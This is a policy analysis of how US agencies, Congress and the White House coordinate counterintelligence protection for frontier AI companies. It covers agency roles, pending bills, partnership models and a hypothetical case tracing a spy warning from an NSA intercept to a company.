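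The agencies might also want different things. FBI agents might ask the company to leave the engineer's access alone for a month while they identify the businessman's other contacts. CISA might want to warn similar companies at once. The NSA might prefer that nobody act, because acting could reveal to the foreign service that Americans were reading its messages. Each position is reasonable, and only the White House can overrule all the agencies, because they belong to four departments and ODNI.

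### What former officials told Congress

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee heard criticism of US counterintelligence, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind because, after September 11, counterterrorism took resources from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Frank Cilluffo wanted officials to rethink counterintelligence because the government alone no longer "holds the keys". Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, agreed that private companies are now major targets, but he also criticized the administration for easing limits on chip exports to China.

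These witnesses had all left government, so they could ask for more resources without saying what to cut. Defense One makes the more specific criticism that the White House has told agencies to help protect advanced AI but hasn't set up a counterintelligence framework comparable to the one for quantum computing. Recent White House orders give the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting quantum research from foreign spies.

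Another witness, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) had held a hearing on the states six days earlier and said "significant gaps" in federal counterintelligence had pushed them to act. But local police matter to AI companies. The case of the Russian who followed Palantir's staff, for example, began with a 911 call.

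Companies have also struggled to find the right federal office. Several years ago, Drake wrote in War on the Rocks that the FBI's one official link to industry was its Office of Private Sector, which mostly filtered companies' access to the field offices and had a mandate ranging from terrorism to ordinary crime. The office may have improved since then, but in August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in how the government engages AI firms about foreign spying. The committee directed NCSC and the FBI's counterintelligence division to write a joint strategy for briefing those firms.

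### The fight over who runs counterintelligence

NCSC seems the natural agency to lead because its director is by law the head of national counterintelligence. But in 2022 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the center lacked a clear mission and did not have enough authority or money. The committee suspected that being part of ODNI slowed the center down. It also found that counterintelligence officials did not agree on what to do.

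In 2025, Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, proposed the SECURE Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Follow Rick Crawford's plan to fix counterintelligence*, it would have created a center under the Director of National Intelligence with the staff and powers that NCSC lacks. His committee included the proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which calls the center the National Counterintelligence Center.

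*U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025), from Crawford's House Intelligence Committee, collects favorable comments on the proposal. John Schindler, a former NSA counterintelligence officer, called it intelligent and forward-thinking. Sam Faddis, formerly of the CIA, liked the more vigorous approach but asked who would run the operations, since he thought the FBI didn't know how and the CIA had "lost its edge". His question is a good one because a new center would have to recruit from the agencies it was meant to improve.

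The FBI objected strongly. *FBI slams House proposal to grant Tulsi Gabbard leading role on counterintelligence* quotes a letter to Congress in which the bureau predicted "serious and long-lasting damage" to national security and mentioned objections from other intelligence agencies. Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence*, summarizing a New York Times story, dates the dispute to October 2025 and calls the letter unusual.

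The FBI was defending its own power, but it also had a reasonable case. It conducts searches and wiretaps in the United States under court supervision and Justice Department rules, and an intelligence director has little experience with either. Some of the resistance was probably about Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time. Jay Clayton now has the job, so that part of the objection no longer applies.

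By contrast, another 2025 bill would have moved NCSC into the FBI's counterintelligence division within 180 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *What the 2025 ODNI Reform Act Means for the Intelligence Community* (2025). Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that September that ODNI was considering cuts to NCSC. A few months earlier, the nominee to lead NCSC had told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) that the center could be a "nerve center" for the agencies and a critical contact for private industry.

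Neither bill seems to have become law. The U.S. Code provision that created NCSC places it in ODNI and gives it the job of leading strategic planning, and the Senate was still giving it assignments in August 2026. The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills are more modest:

- The House Intelligence Committee describes its approach as "iterative progress". Its bill would make the FBI account more clearly for what it spends on counterterrorism and on counterintelligence, and would expand NCSC's work with state and local governments.
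- The Senate Intelligence Committee would create counterintelligence offices at the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its bill also specifies that the Director of National Intelligence has no police or subpoena powers and no "internal security functions", so the director could hardly take over the FBI's cases.

Congress still has to pass a final version. If that version resembles the committees' bills, it will add counterintelligence offices but still not put a single chief over them.

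### The NSA's growing role

The NSA's main office for this work is its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private companies. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. An unreleased commercial model doesn't obviously fall under either, although the center also promises to use intelligence to help industry defend the nation's AI in general.

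The Senate bill would give the center a clearer job. The center would run a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. It would also provide a test-bed where outside researchers could study AI security and test models before release.

Some of this collaboration appears to have already begun. In December 2026, the NSA told Lotz that it was working with the labs so that American technology "stays secure and can be developed at full speed with confidence", and denied slowing down advances in technology.

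The agency was answering VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China would steal the work. It's unclear whether all three paused. VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

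DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the NSA didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA's denial doesn't rule this out, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology overall.

The request may well have been sensible, because a mathematical method for breaking encryption could be short enough to memorize, and no frontier company can promise to keep a determined state out. VandeHei thinks the episode shows smart, proactive government. Soon afterwards, on December 5, two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

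Still, if VandeHei is right, the voluntary system was partly compulsory, though not openly. A company can decline an FBI briefing with little consequence, but it may find an NSA request much harder to refuse if the NSA is also examining its next model. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA is using that power well.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump chose Clayton to lead a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

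Trump told the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. This charter is very broad and doesn't specifically mention espionage. The announcement set no evident deadline for the force, and the deadlines the force negotiated in December, for auditors and safety controls, apply to the companies.

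Clayton is nevertheless well placed to connect the agencies. As director of national intelligence, he oversees NCSC and has some authority over the NSA and the FBI's intelligence work, and the force gives him direct access to the president. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice. But the arrangement depends on Clayton and Trump. A new director might not have the president's attention, and no law requires the force to exist.

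### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have recently had to answer to the White House as well. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Two former officials later said that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

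The center is in poor shape. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Commerce hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

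Critics fear that political staff will soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen. If the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether the critics are right, so resuming the reports would be a good test of its independence.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft, would establish the center in law at the Commerce Department. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. These changes would make CAISSI better at testing models, but would not make it a counterintelligence agency. CAISSI could help the other agencies decide which models most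 need protection.

### Four ways to work together

The government and industry have tried several kinds of partnership, and none was designed for an engineer whom a foreign service has recruited.

| Partnership | Who joins | What the government gives | What companies give | Legal position | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Defense contractors, security firms and a few AI companies | Warnings based on intelligence, and some free security services | Details of attacks | Contracts and information-sharing law | Grew quickly; little public evidence of attacks prevented |
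| Sector information-sharing centers | Companies in one industry, such as banking | Alerts and some classified briefings | Signs of attack, often anonymously | Membership rules and information-sharing law | Strong in banking, uneven elsewhere |
| Enduring Security Framework | A small group of technology and defense companies | Secret briefings for executives | Engineers who can fix the problem | Worked under an advisory council that no longer exists | One claimed major success |
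| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Nothing formal; agencies aren't members | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | A private agreement, with some antitrust risk | Too new to judge |

The NSA's collaboration center has the widest reach. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. But membership figures don't show how many attacks the center stopped, and its work mostly concerns hackers.

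Banks founded their information-sharing center in 1999. It works well partly because the same criminals attack many banks, and a bank loses little by telling a rival about a fraudulent email. AI companies are in a similar position with distillation, but they have less reason to share news of a stolen training method, because doing so would reveal that the method existed.

The Enduring Security Framework is the closest precedent for helping frontier companies. The NSA and other agencies gave technology executives temporary clearances, told them about a specific danger and asked them to fix it. In 2013 NSA officials said on television that they had worked with computer makers to stop a foreign plan to disable machines by corrupting the software that starts them. Some outside experts doubted the danger was as great as the officials claimed. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished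 the advisory council under which the framework operated, and the framework's current status is unclear.

The Frontier Model Forum began in 2023. Congress consults it, and its director testified beside a Google executive at a House hearing on AI security (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, but they can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages, so they can share only what they notice themselves.

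### How a warning reaches a company

The following imaginary case involves real obstacles. On March 1, the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer reports that an engineer at an American AI company is deep in debt and has agreed to meet in Singapore on March 29. The message also contains the address of a server that the officer's service uses to receive stolen files.

The NSA normally hides Americans' names in its reports, so the first version refers only to "a US person". The FBI has to ask for the name and explain why it needs to know. The Senate bill would put the existing policy on such requests into law. Suppose the FBI gets the name on March 6.

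Agents now have to choose between warning the company and watching the engineer. Watching could lead them to the foreign officer and other recruits, but it could also give the engineer three more weeks to copy files. The company has no say because it doesn't know the agents are making this choice.

Suppose the FBI decides to warn the company. The original message is highly classified because the foreign intelligence service would change its codes if it learned that Americans could read them. Analysts therefore write a version that doesn't reveal the source, perhaps warning that a foreign service is approaching staff who travel to Singapore. If 400 employees go there every year, the warning is almost useless.

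The company's security chief could do much more with the full message but may not have a clearance, and getting one could take eight months. The Senate committee favors faster clearance decisions or "one-time read-ins", which let a person hear a particular secret without a general clearance. A read-in could cut the delay to a day or two, especially if officials had already vetted the chief.

The Privacy Act restricts what an agency may reveal from its files about a citizen or permanent resident, so agents need an exception to share that information. They also have to be careful what they ask a company to do. A company can usually search its own laptops under its own policies, but if the FBI requests the search, a court may treat it as a government search, which normally requires a warrant.

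The company then has to act on evidence it can't show anyone. If it suspends the engineer and the warning is wrong, it may face a lawsuit and be unable to produce the message in court. Its lawyers will probably suggest something milder, such as reviewing the access of everyone on the engineer's team, which is fairer to the engineer and less likely to reveal the source.

When two competitors may be losing files to the same server, sharing its address with them is fairly easy. Warning them not to hire an engineer suspected of theft is much riskier, because the engineer could sue for defamation and the companies might appear to be colluding on hiring. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to recruit one another's employees.

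### The information-sharing law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove some of these obstacles. It lets companies monitor their own networks and share technical signs of an attack with one another or the government. A company that follows its rules gets protection from lawsuits, and competitors get an antitrust exemption for sharing this information. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

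The law would cover the server's address but probably not the engineer's debts or a description of the foreign officer, because it deals with attacks on computers rather than recruitment. It also favors reports to Homeland Security. A company that reports an attack directly to the NSA or the FBI generally doesn't get the full protection from lawsuits, which complicates the NSA's current offer to help.

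The sharing law's legal status is also precarious. It expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November with a short extension, then extended it again until the end of September 2026. The stopgap spending act that followed has a December 11 deadline, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move to March 19, 2027. It isn't clear whether either measure renews the sharing law, so a company's lawyers should check that it is in force before relying on it.

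Two proposals in Congress deal specifically with AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the antitrust bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. An amendment filed in the House in June has a similar aim, but would deny protection if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission found that companies were acting in bad faith. That limit is sensible because a few large companies could otherwise use security meetings to discuss prices or hiring. Neither proposal would solve the problem of the engineer's name.

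### Who should do what

The FBI should probably take a company's first call about a suspicious person, because it has local offices and the power to investigate. The NSA is better placed to provide technical help and warnings from abroad. Even if the intelligence agencies led the search for companies that have become valuable to foreign spies, as Feith proposes, the FBI could still handle individual cases. NCSC could keep the list of companies and make sure each one has one named contact.

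A White House official would still have to settle disputes quickly, and Clayton could do this now. In the imaginary case, the most useful rule would be a three-day deadline, after which the FBI would have to persuade someone outside the bureau that continuing to watch the engineer was worth the risk to the company.

Each side has information the other needs. The government should give companies warnings specific enough to act on and answer promptly when a company reports something. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants officials to ask companies, on a voluntary basis, about intrusions, attempts to copy models, sabotage and foreign misuse of their products. Suspicious job applications would be a useful addition to that list. Nextgov reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there. A single AI company may see only a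 few such applicants, but the FBI could compare them with Amazon's.

Companies shouldn't get help attacking foreign networks. Drake wanted industry to have an operational role, but the Senate bill would bar intelligence agencies from supporting private offensive cyber operations outside government authority. That ban seems wise because a company that attacked the wrong server could start a dispute between states.

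### The risks of getting too close

Closer cooperation could lead AI companies to inform on their employees. Companies can already read their staff's work messages, while the FBI usually needs legal process to get them. If companies routinely passed such material to the government to stay on good terms, employees would lose much of the protection that legal process gives them. Workers with family in China would probably suffer most, as they did under the China Initiative. The number of investigations closed without charges, which John Yang wants from the Justice Department, would be useful here too.

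Companies would also be trusting the government with their secrets. Nextgov reported in November that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and ODNI. Agencies should therefore collect as little as they can about AI companies' weaknesses.

Favoritism is another danger. A company warned days before its competitors has an advantage, and the largest developers have the best connections. People also move between government and industry. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, to lead CISA, according to Nextgov. He may be an excellent choice, since Palantir has recently been a target itself, but the company also sells software to the government. Agencies could reduce the problem by publishing criteria for who gets warnings and sending urgent ones to every affected company at the same time.

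The hardest conflict is that the agencies protecting AI companies are also their customers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a June directive that told national security agencies both to use AI companies' models more and to guard them from foreign adversaries. The House Intelligence Committee also wants to greatly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence and cyber missions. An official in a hurry to use a model may overlook its developer's poor security, and one negotiating a contract could use a security review to pressure a reluctant company. Anthropic has some reason to worry about such pressure after its dispute with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

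Agencies could keep purchasing officials away from counterintelligence files and let an inspector general check that they do. But this wouldn't resolve the NSA's conflict between protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones. If the NSA finds a flaw in software that both American and Chinese AI companies use, it can tell the maker or secretly exploit the flaw against China. The government has a process for making such choices. The Senate bill would have the NSA's director assess whether that process handles AI flaws adequately, but it might be better to ask someone outside the NSA.
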